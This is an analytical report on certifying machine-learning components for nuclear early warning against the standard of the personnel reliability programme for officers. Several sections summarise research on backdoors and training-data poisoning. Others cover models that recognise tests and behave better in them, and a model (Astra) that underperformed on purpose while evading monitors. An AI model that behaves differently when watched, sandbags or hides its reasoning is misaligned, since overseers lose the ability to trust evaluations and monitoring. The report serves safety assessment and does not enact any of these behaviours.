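*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured a mild case of the same effect. It studies how well language models can tell a transcript of a test from a transcript of real use, by asking each model questions about the transcripts. An earlier team had picked five questions that worked well, at a reasonable cost, on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues compared this fixed set with questions they chose separately for each of four newer models. The fixed set scored up to 0.08 lower, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With one of the four, GPT-5.4, it did about as well as the tailored questions, and Li and colleagues conclude that testers cannot determine in advance which models a fixed set will suit. The earlier team had tuned the set on one population and used it on others, as A's owners would if they tuned A on peacetime recordings, although a set of questions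 isn't a neural network.

An officer also trains on scenarios that may look nothing like a real attack. But the PRP selects for adaptability, and an officer who sees a strange display can at least say that it is strange. Engineers try to give models a similar ability through novelty detection, which compares each new input with the types of input in the training data. The National Academies say this is unreliable because a classifier learns only the features that help it separate its known classes. If a new kind of object differs from the old ones in some other way, the classifier represents it much like a familiar object, and the detector does not flag it.

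Engineers can also define the conditions in which a system may operate and prevent it from working outside them. A driver-assistance system might work only on motorways, by day and in good weather. But if it relies on a learned component to recognise fog, that component will sometimes be wrong. For A, the equivalent rule might be "ordinary peacetime conditions only", but A would then withdraw its labels at the start of the crisis its owners bought it for.

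Component B also faces distribution shift, perhaps in a form that is harder to notice. An officer can check A's label against the raw readings. B summarises reports, which under bombardment would be written by tired people who use abbreviations and contradict each other. Its summaries would still be fluent, and would look much the same to the commander as before.

### Backdoors

Unlike distribution shift, which is accidental, a backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model. It appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

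In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) examine how well a dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but the company holds a secret key that lets it get whichever decision it wants by slightly changing any application. They prove two main results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor, both under standard cryptographic assumptions.

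One result concerns a bank that can only run the classifier and look at its answers. A supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that, without the key, finding even one input on which the original and altered versions differ would take an infeasible amount of computing, so even billions of tests would not help. The zero-failure bound would still be correct, because the failure rate on randomly chosen inputs is tiny, but it would not apply to inputs chosen by someone with the key.

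The other result concerns a bank that can examine everything, including the parameters and the training data. For certain training methods, the supplier can use the agreed data and algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers that start the training. No efficient procedure can then tell the resulting network from one trained without tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a technique called random Fourier features and for a simple type of network with one hidden layer. They did not prove it for the deep networks that engineers would probably choose for A or B, and they call the result a proof of concept.

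The second result limits proofs of local robustness, which show that no small change to an input alters the label. A sound proof tool can never certify the backdoored network for changes as large as the backdoor uses, because such changes do alter its labels. If the tool regularly certified networks made by the same method without a backdoor, it could be used to tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out for any tool that finishes in a feasible time. So wherever backdoors of this kind are possible, the tool must nearly always fail to certify networks without them too.

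Goldwasser and colleagues consider some defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. One is to train the delivered network a little further, but they show that the backdoors in their first construction survive this. Another is to add random noise to each input before classifying it. This works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, and a supplier who knows about the noise can plan for it.

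### Poisoned training data

A supplier fully controls training, but an outsider might be able to contribute only some of the data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, much of which strangers can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much of that text an attacker would need to control.

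The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. For each model size they used a suitable amount of clean text, and for the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and ran each combination three times. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became when they added the trigger to 300 test prompts.

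The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, some 600 times the 250 that were enough.

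Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests of ability, so an examiner who looked only at the scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

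The experiment doesn't show that an outsider could plant something dangerous in a finished product. Anthropic stresses that the backdoors were simple and the behaviours low-stakes. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training companies do afterwards, and earlier studies are inconclusive. It is also unknown whether subtler behaviour, such as leaving one country's troop movements out of a summary, would take more than 250 documents to plant.

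*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result. Attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot hide the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. To plant the rule, the attacker gives a training procedure some examples with the trigger and some without, and it produces a model that responds only to those with the trigger. The procedure has therefore learned the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run it too and recover the rule about as accurately. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples cannot be planted this way.

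Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when cryptographers believed the rule to be unlearnable. The result doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because the supplier in their scenario tampers with the random numbers rather than the labels.

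Kaneko assumes in his proof that the defender already has a good collection of triggers. He says that access to a model's parameters does not provide one, and that in practice examples come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from analysis of past incidents. A company that sells chatbots may see the same attack hundreds of times, while the owners of a nuclear warning system might see a trigger only once, when the attacker uses it at a chosen moment.

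Both components are vulnerable to backdoors, but an attacker would reach them by different routes. A trigger for Component A has to still work after a satellite's sensor captures it, and the component's data would come from a few government sources rather than the public web. Its main risk is a dishonest or compromised supplier. Component B would probably start from a large commercial model trained on web text, and anyone whose words end up in an intelligence report could deliver a trigger to it.

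### Background checks and provenance records

People pose a similar problem. An officer recruited by a foreign intelligence service may pass every exam and behave perfectly until the day the service asks for something. To detect such recruits, the PRP relies on regular investigations of each officer's history rather than on tests. This can work because recruitment tends to leave traces, such as debts, contacts or unexplained money.

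In principle, a model's owners can have a complete record of its training. Nobody could list everything an officer has ever read, but developers can keep every document, every version of the training program and every random number used in training. An officer who is loyal at certification can also accept money two years later, which is why the PRP keeps monitoring officers. A model stops changing once it is frozen, so its owners need only check that the file in service is still the one they approved, by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each.

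Poisoned documents can be hard to find even in a complete record of the training data. An investigator who reads an officer's bank statements knows what a suspicious payment looks like, but an auditor may not know what makes a training document bad. The largest model in the poisoning experiment was trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents, among which an auditor would have to find 250 bad ones. Those contained gibberish and would be easy to filter out, but a competent attacker would presumably write something more plausible. The record is more useful after a suspicion arises, when investigators can search for documents containing the suspected trigger.

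Goldwasser and colleagues show that records of the data and the algorithm are not enough, because the supplier they describe is honest about both. The buyer also has to know where the random numbers came from. They suggest that the buyer could supply them, that the supplier could prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. The supplier would then prove mathematically that it had carried out the computation as agreed, which takes considerably more work than the training alone. They add that this covers only a supplier of computing power. A supplier hired for its expertise is much harder to check, because there is no agreed procedure to compare its work with.

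For Component A, the owners could avoid much of this by choosing the random numbers themselves and training the model on their own computers, with data from sources they control. That would be expensive for a classifier, but probably not prohibitive. For Component B, they would have to build a large language model from scratch. If they start from a commercial model instead, they have to rely on someone else's record of its history, which may be incomplete.

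A model's provenance also includes the people who worked on it. Souly and colleagues note that companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate. The engineers and labellers who prepare a model for NC3 could do lasting damage without access to a weapon or a code. It would make sense to screen them at least as carefully as the officers who later read the model's output.

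### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025. Li and colleagues report that Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading language models which were which.

They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guesses gets 0.5. The best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carried out a task with software tools.

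Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit because they asked the models directly, and a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which the researchers say no one has tested.

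*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, shows that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to follow written rules against covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging a task, and then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

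These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers searched that reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. The share of samples with such remarks rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini. Further experiments with o3 showed that reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement might exist only in tests.

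A rough calculation gives an upper limit for that part. The extra remarks appeared in 2.2 per cent of o3's samples, so even if every one prevented a covert action, they would account for less than a fifth of the fall. For o4-mini, they could account for about half. But the calculation covers only awareness that the models stated.

Apollo Research and OpenAI also compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental training run. The run used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. It aimed only to make the model more capable and included no safety training, yet remarks about being evaluated rose from 2.0 per cent of samples in the early version to 20.6 per cent in the late one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, later explained that the run was part of o3's training. They found that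 remarks about being in a test of good conduct stayed at zero in tests of ability. More general reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the work, which they call metagaming, increased in tests of both conduct and ability.

In one of their examples, a test tempts the model to falsify a log. The late version reasoned about scoring or oversight in 54.9 per cent of samples and misbehaved in 95.2 per cent. By the time OpenAI released o3, after more training, those figures had fallen to 2.7 and 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about the scoring.

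Developers' reports on newer models give no reason to think the problem has gone away. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized", and it also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluation significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI amended the Astra report in September to say that readers should interpret its results on good conduct alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. The figures of 20.6 and 41.1 per cent do not show a trend, because the models and probably the tests were different.

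A model is sometimes aware that it is being tested but doesn't mention this in its written reasoning. Researchers can look for such awareness with interpretability methods, which examine the model's internal computations. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, the internal signals suggested awareness in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of individual turns, 6.5 per cent showed awareness only in the internal signals, and 1.1 per cent mentioned it in the text.

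Anthropic has also tested the effect of suppressing such signals. The newsletter thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, or that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would wonder about real requests too.

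Awareness weakens the evidence from mass testing by an amount that is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, and recognises a share a of them. Then only n(1 − a) of n clean tests count, and the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour rises from 3/n to

3 / (n(1 − a))

If a model passes 3 million tests without a failure but recognises 80 per cent of them as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate in service rises from one in a million to five in a million, which is tolerable. If it recognises 99.9 per cent, the limit is one in 1,000, and if it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. Present models don't seem to be close to that, but the newer ones are closer than the older ones, and nobody has a reliable way of measuring how many tests a model recognises when it doesn't mention recognising them.

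### Making a good impression

Candidates for nuclear duty always know when they are being interviewed, and most try to make a good impression. This does little harm when the test is of a skill, because wanting to impress an examiner doesn't enable someone to read a radar display. It matters much more for temperament, honesty and drinking habits, where the certifying official wants to know how the person normally behaves. The PRP therefore treats the interview as only a small part of the evidence and relies on continued observation, since few people can keep up an act on and off duty for years.

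A model's owners can also watch it in service and record everything it writes. OpenAI monitors Astra for signs of misbehaviour whenever outside customers let it use software tools. But OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it managed to underperform on purpose without being detected. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show how likely it is to do this unprompted. Still, its ability to evade monitors makes continuous observation less reassuring than it is for an officer, who can't easily hide a hangover from the whole crew.

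Testers can also make their tests look more like real work, which should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Testers could do the same for Component B by using real intelligence reports from past crises, as long as the model's training data did not include how those crises ended.

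Evaluation awareness is a problem for Component B but hardly one for Component A. If testers replay a recording to A in exactly the format that the satellite uses, A receives the same numbers as it did in service, and a frozen classifier with no memory between records will return the same label. A may respond differently to simulated launches because the simulator leaves some regular pattern in them, but that is distribution shift, which more realistic simulation would reduce.

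B could also make the opposite mistake and take a real crisis for an exercise. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it concludes a scenario is simulated and its actions have no consequences. Almost everything written about nuclear missile attacks describes exercises, war games or fiction, and in a real crisis B would receive reports that resemble an exercise far more than they resemble its daily work. Unlike B, a watch officer who suspects a drill can telephone someone and ask.

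## What can be learned by replaying a failure exactly?

Suppose Component A labels a gas flare as a missile launch, and the watch officer catches the mistake by checking the raw readings. A's owners can later load the same parameters onto a spare computer, feed in the same readings and get the same wrong label. They can then make the flare dimmer or move it a hundred kilometres, running A again after each change, as many times as they like. If the label changes, they have found something the mistake depended on.

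An officer who made the same mistake could only describe it afterward. By morning the officer knows that the readings came from a flare, has probably discussed it with the crew, and would treat the same readings differently. Investigators could show the recording to a second officer, but that would test a different person's judgment.

Memory is also a poor record. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, a former CIA director, on a night-time call that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, remembered receiving. The caller reported 250 Soviet missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. Gates blames exercise tapes in a computer, and the Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979. But the figure of 2,200 seems to fit the false alarm of 3 June 1980 better. According to Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts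 from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), that alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington, when a faulty chip was replacing zeros with twos in the missile counts. Brzezinski may have confused the two alarms, but this can't be checked by replaying what happened to him that night.

### What the owners have to save

Replay works only if the owners have saved everything that affected the output.

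| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The owners test a different version, which doesn't make the mistake |
| Software and hardware versions | The computer rounds numbers differently, or prepares the raw readings in another way |
| Random seeds, the numbers that start any random process | The model makes different random choices |
| The complete input | The missing part may have caused the mistake |
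| Responses from sensors and software tools | A repeated query brings back different data |

For Component B, which summarises intelligence, the complete input includes its standing instructions and the order in which it received the reports. If B searched an archive while writing, its owners also need the documents the search returned. The same search a week later might return different ones, so the owners should give B the saved results instead of letting it search again.

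Hart and Goldwater found that in June 1980 NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that runs the missile warning centre in Colorado, could not see what its computers were sending to other command posts. This left an important gap in its records. On 3 June, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed missiles approaching from submarines, while NORAD's own displays showed none.

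NORAD then tried to replay the failure. Its staff analysed the data recordings, installed a "software trap" and returned all the computers to their 3 June configuration (Budura, 1980, *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper). The error came back on 6 June, but they were using the live system, so Strategic Air Command received another false warning and its bomber crews started their engines for the second time that week. The investigators blamed the chip, but according to the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Harold Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not get it to fail again under test.

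A frozen model is much easier to replay safely. NORAD needed a separate test centre that duplicated its warning computers, at a cost of $16 million according to the congressional auditors' report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981). Component A's owners need a copy of the model and a computer with no connection to the warning network. If their record is complete and the copy gives the right label on a healthy machine, they have reason to suspect the original hardware. They might still struggle to prove it, as NORAD did, because an intermittent fault may not appear during testing.

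### Why a language model may not repeat itself

Component B, a language model, is also difficult to replay exactly. It gives every possible next word a score and then chooses one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the model always takes the word with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

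Part of the reason is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. Rounding removes the 0.1 from the sum, so the answer is 0. If the computer subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, the answer is 0.1.

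In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that many engineers were mostly wrong to blame parallel processing for rounding that differs from run to run. A graphics chip performs many calculations at once, and the rounding would differ if it added up the results in whatever order they finished. But a typical run of a language model contains hardly any of the "atomic add" operations that would let the finishing order affect a sum, they observed (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Batch-Invariant Kernels* (Chugh) explains that a well-written program therefore already gives identical results if it repeats exactly the same calculation.

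But a busy server doesn't repeat exactly the same calculation. It processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. Berkowitz explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism In LLM Inference* that the arithmetic changes with the size of the batch. The program might split a long sum into four parts when it handles one request and into two when it handles eight. This shifts the scores for possible next words very slightly, which matters only if two words are almost tied. If the model then picks the other word, the rest of the text follows from that word and may be quite different.

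Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software company's account of the Thinking Machines work, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. All the outputs matched once engineers used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph puts the slowdown at about 34 per cent, so a ten-second summary might take a little over thirteen seconds. The slowdown presumably varies with the model and the hardware, but even twice that would be acceptable for B. Its owners could also run it on their own server with one request at a time, though this would waste much of the server's capacity.

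Suppose they did neither, and B left a report of troop movements out of a summary. They could run the same prompt 1,000 times under ordinary conditions. If 30 of the outputs had the omission, they would know that the chance of the mistake was about 3 per cent. They could then remove one source document at a time and see whether the rate changed. With 1,000 runs for each version, they could detect a rise to 6 per cent but not a rise to 3.5 per cent. Checking the outputs would be fairly quick, because they already know which sentence to look for.

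The text of an exact replay also contains no clue that B is being tested, but investigators could introduce one later by editing it clumsily.

Component A is less sensitive to all this. Tiny rounding differences can change its label only when two labels are nearly tied, and its owners could easily process one record at a time on fixed hardware.

### The moon over Thule

Records modelled on old false alarms would suit this kind of investigation. One of the best-known false alarms came from the radar station at Thule in Greenland, part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. In this example, A's owners have also trained it on radar echoes.

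The radar at Thule had been in initial operation for only a few days when the moon rose in front of it on 5 October 1960. It scanned the sky in two flat beams, or fans, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study, the moon set off a level-five alarm, the highest at the time. The system reported an object in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one. It predicted no point of impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false.

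Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues agree in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that NORAD and Strategic Air Command both dismissed the alarm, but they mention echoes in only one fan. Wright (2015) gives the more dramatic popular version in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writing that the radar signalled a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Neither of the two older accounts gives that figure.

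Radomes' *BMEWS*, a history by radar-station enthusiasts, says that the angles and speeds did not fit a real missile but that the number of echoes overwhelmed the system. Engineers solved the problem by making the receiver change frequency every second and a half whenever they expected the moon. An echo from the moon takes more than two and a half seconds to return, so it arrived after the receiver had changed frequency, whereas an echo from a missile at the radar's full range of 2,500 nautical miles takes about three hundredths of a second.

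Suppose A labels a record of this kind "missile launch". A's owners weaken the echoes, and the label changes to "natural source". They then restore the echoes and stretch the gap between the two fans from 20 minutes to an hour, but the label is still "missile launch". This shows that the label depended on the strength of the echoes and very little on timing. That is a serious fault, because Ray puts a missile's entire flight from the Soviet Union at between 33 and 46 minutes.

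Changing one thing at a time can miss redundant causes. If either the strength of the echoes or their number is enough to produce the wrong label, removing only one leaves the label wrong, and the owners may conclude that neither matters. They would have to change both together. Keeping or removing each of 20 features gives about a million combinations, which ten thousand copies of A could run in about ten seconds, at a tenth of a second each. But many of the combinations would be physically impossible, and A's mistakes on those might never matter.

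### The test that reached NORAD's displays

On 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD showed a mass missile attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Brown's report on the incident for Carter to read. The warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none of the missiles. Officers at several command posts noticed such contradictions within about a minute and formally judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

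Software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the regular warning display. The U.S. Space Force says the simulation was meant to run on an off-line backup system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of tests and analysis that his command could not replicate the precise failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

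If A received those simulated messages, it would probably label them "missile launch". This would be hard to call a mistake, since people had written the simulation to resemble an attack and none of A's four labels means "test data". A's owners could vary the number or timing of the missiles for weeks without finding out what went wrong, because the best evidence was in the satellite and radar readings.

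If A also receives those readings, the owners can check whether it uses them by running it twice on the same launch messages, once with silent sensors and once with sensors that show matching launches. If A outputs "missile launch" both times with equal confidence, it isn't using the evidence that the officers relied on. But if A receives only the messages, replaying it won't reveal the cause. The owners would have to investigate the links and people around it, which they can't restore from a file.

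### What investigators and certifiers gain

Replay shows which features of the input affected the label, but it doesn't explain why A responded to them as it did. Perhaps the missiles in its training data happened to produce stronger echoes than anything else. Or perhaps the moon's echoes were so far outside the range of the training data that A's answer was more or less arbitrary. In the first case, A should make the same mistake with a large satellite, and in the second it might not. The owners can test both explanations by replaying more altered records, but they can only test explanations that someone has thought of. A fuller explanation would require examining A's internal computations.

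Even when a repair works, it can be hard to predict the next failure from the last. Ray reports that after engineers at Thule stopped the moon from setting off false alarms, electrical interference from passing vehicles and maintenance equipment caused more of them. Once the engineers had fixed that, satellites and their fragments began to set off alarms at both Thule and a sister station in Alaska.

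Goodloe makes a similar distinction about aircraft "black box" recorders. A recorder for a learned component could give investigators valuable evidence after an accident, and engineers could use the data to improve the system. But a certifier has to decide whether to trust a component before it fails, so in his view a recorder doesn't really improve assurance.

That is a little too pessimistic for missile warning, where false indications are common and seldom do harm. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences in the 18 months to June 1980 at which officers evaluated detections of possible threats to North America. A's owners could save every such event and replay it with variations, giving certifiers a growing collection of difficult cases for testing A before they approve it. These cases would help certifiers judge how often A raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss an attack.

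## Is there a causal theory of why models fail, as there is for people?

Replaying a mistake shows which features of the input Component A, the early-warning classifier, responded to. To explain why it responded to them, and to say where it will go wrong next, its owners need a theory of what makes such components fail. The PRP has one for people, although it is rough. A certifying official who learns that an officer drinks heavily can use it to do four things:

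- predict that this officer is more likely than others to make mistakes or break rules
- screen other officers for the same problem, for instance by looking for drink-driving arrests
- treat it, by sending the officer for rehabilitation
- know when it has passed, so that the officer can return to duty

A theory of why models fail should let a certifier do the same.

### The theory behind the suitability factors

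Some of the PRP's nine suitability factors describe causes of unreliability. The Department of Defense reasons that someone deep in debt may turn to crime for money, and that heavy drinking weakens judgment and impulse control. Other factors are closer to symptoms. Careless officers tend to accumulate security violations, but the violations don't make them careless. Symptoms help an official predict unreliability and screen for it, but they don't identify a cause that a doctor could treat.

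The mitigating conditions help officials judge whether the cause of a problem is still present. Emotional instability after a death or the breakup of a marriage counts for less once the person has recovered, as does a crime committed under pressure if the pressure has gone. The department also discounts some misconduct from adolescence or earlier if nothing similar has happened since, presumably because most people grow out of it.

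In principle, alcohol use disorder passes all four tests. Doctors can diagnose and treat it, and the year of aftercare before reinstatement allows time for a relapse to become apparent. The department doesn't explain why it chose a year, so administrative convenience may have played a part.

The PRP disqualifies anyone who has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks, whereas cannabis use before joining the service need not be disqualifying. This is probably because officials can't tell which former users will have a flashback, have no treatment to prescribe, and can't say when the danger is over. Reinstatement usually requires that the cause of disqualification no longer exist, but past drug use can't be undone. In effect, the PRP excludes people when officials can foresee a danger but can't treat it or tell when it has passed. A certifier could reasonably apply the same rule to a model.

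### Putting a number on stress

The PRP names causes of unreliability without estimating how much each one matters. Nuclear power stations need estimates, so their analysts use human reliability analysis, which assigns a probability to an operator's mistake. A performance-shaping factor is a condition, such as stress or fatigue, that raises or lowers this probability. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its basic formula is

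P(error) = nominal error probability × M₁ × M₂ × … × M₈

Each M is the multiplier for one of eight factors, and it equals 1 if the factor makes no difference. The nominal probability is 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do) and 0.001 for action (such as turning a dial). Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, trace these figures and the multipliers to their sources. Many come from THERP, an older method whose handbook appeared in 1983. The table gives some of the diagnosis multipliers from NUREG/CR-6883, the 2005 manual for SPAR-H.

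| Condition | Multiplier | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Barely enough time | 10 | THERP's estimate for diagnosis within 20 minutes instead of 30 |
| High stress | 2 | THERP's figure for a heavy workload |
| Extreme stress | 5 | THERP's figure for step-by-step tasks under threat |
| Highly complex task | 5 | THERP's estimate for six alarms at once |
| Degraded fitness for duty | 5 | HEART, another reliability method, made slightly more cautious |
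| Good work processes | 0.8 | CREAM, another reliability method |

Suppose an analyst applied SPAR-H to a watch officer who is under high stress and has barely enough time to decide whether a warning is real. The probability of a wrong diagnosis is the base rate of 0.01, multiplied by 10 for the short time and by 2 for the stress, which gives 0.2. The officer must then report the decision. If there is enough time to report it, only the stress multiplier applies, and the probability of a slip is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. The total probability of error is about 0.202.

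But the analyst shouldn't count one cause twice. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) say that two factors should both count against the operator only if each is a problem in its own right. If the officer is stressed only because time is short, the analyst counts just one of the two, and the probability of a wrong diagnosis falls to 0.1.

In a worse case, the officer has barely enough time, extreme stress and a highly complex situation. The multipliers come to 250, and 0.01 × 250 is 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors count against the operator, NUREG/CR-6883 therefore uses a correction, in which N is the nominal probability and M is the product of the multipliers:

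P(error) = NM / (N(M − 1) + 1)

This gives 2.5/3.49, or about 0.72. The correction keeps the result below 1, but it isn't based on any observation of how time, stress and complexity combine.

The precision of such figures is misleading. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not multiply in this way or act independently, and that the method does not guarantee valid estimates. Experts estimated several of the values, including most of those for conditions that improve performance. The probability of a wrong diagnosis under extreme stress is 0.25 in THERP but 0.05 with SPAR-H's multiplier. Data are scarce because it is difficult and ethically doubtful to frighten people severely in an experiment.

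A newer Nuclear Regulatory Commission method, IDHEAS-ECA, goes further into how mistakes arise. It divides an operator's work into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams, then considers how each could fail. The commission also paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how the method turns conditions into error probabilities, which was evidently still unsettled.

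Analysts can use SPAR-H to predict that people will make more mistakes in a rushed and confusing situation, but not which people. Whaley and colleagues point out that an analyst doesn't know who will be on duty and that everyone handles stress a little differently. The PRP is meant for predictions about individuals, where the evidence is weaker.

### How well the human theory predicts

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, collected the PRP's yearly decertification figures for 1975 to 1990, which add up to 66,133. The annual rate peaked at 5.0 per cent in 1978 and had fallen to 2.9 per cent by 1990.

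Drug abuse was the largest cause, at 30 per cent of decertifications over the whole period. Mental, physical or character traits accounted for 20 per cent, courts-martial and similar misconduct for 16, and poor attitude for 15. Alcohol abuse accounted for about 10 per cent and negligence for 8.

Abrams found no evidence that laxer monitoring explained the falling rate. He attributes most of the decline to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981, after which decertifications for drug abuse dropped. The causal theory succeeded here because the services had identified drug abuse as a cause of failure, could detect it with urine tests and could deter it. Decertifications for alcohol abuse rose, but alcohol is legal and leaves the body within hours.

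The theory did much worse with a few grave cases. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four men who had held PRP certification and served at the submarine base at Bangor, Washington, killed themselves or other people. One was an 18-year-old Marine who shot himself in a guard tower. He had talked about suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but nobody reported it. Another was a missile technician who, by the official account, shot two crewmates and a shop clerk before killing himself. Investigators later learned that he drank to excess, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, none of which his superiors had heard about.

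In those two cases, the suitability factors might well have worked if colleagues had spoken up. The case of another technician, who suffocated an elderly couple, is more troubling because a Navy review reportedly found no problem with his screening. This problem was not new. Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes a 1963 finding that the Navy's most dangerous situations had involved people who showed no sign of psychiatric disturbance when first assigned.

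The warning signs look much clearer afterwards than they could have looked before, since many people drink too much and tell wild stories without killing anyone. The figures for 1990 show how hard it is to pick out the few who will. The programme covered 66,510 people that year and decertified 1,900. If ten of the people covered would have committed a grave act, and officials removed all ten, still only one in 190 of those decertified would have been dangerous in that way.

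Officials also can't check most of their decisions. They hear about it when a certified sailor commits murder, but they never find out what a decertified sailor would have done with access to a missile. The 1990 figures count 1,900 people removed over the course of a year, some of them for a poor attitude or negligence, so they don't support Abrams's conclusion that the nuclear forces contained at least 1,900 unstable people at any one time. The number of dangerous people still in post could have been higher or much lower.

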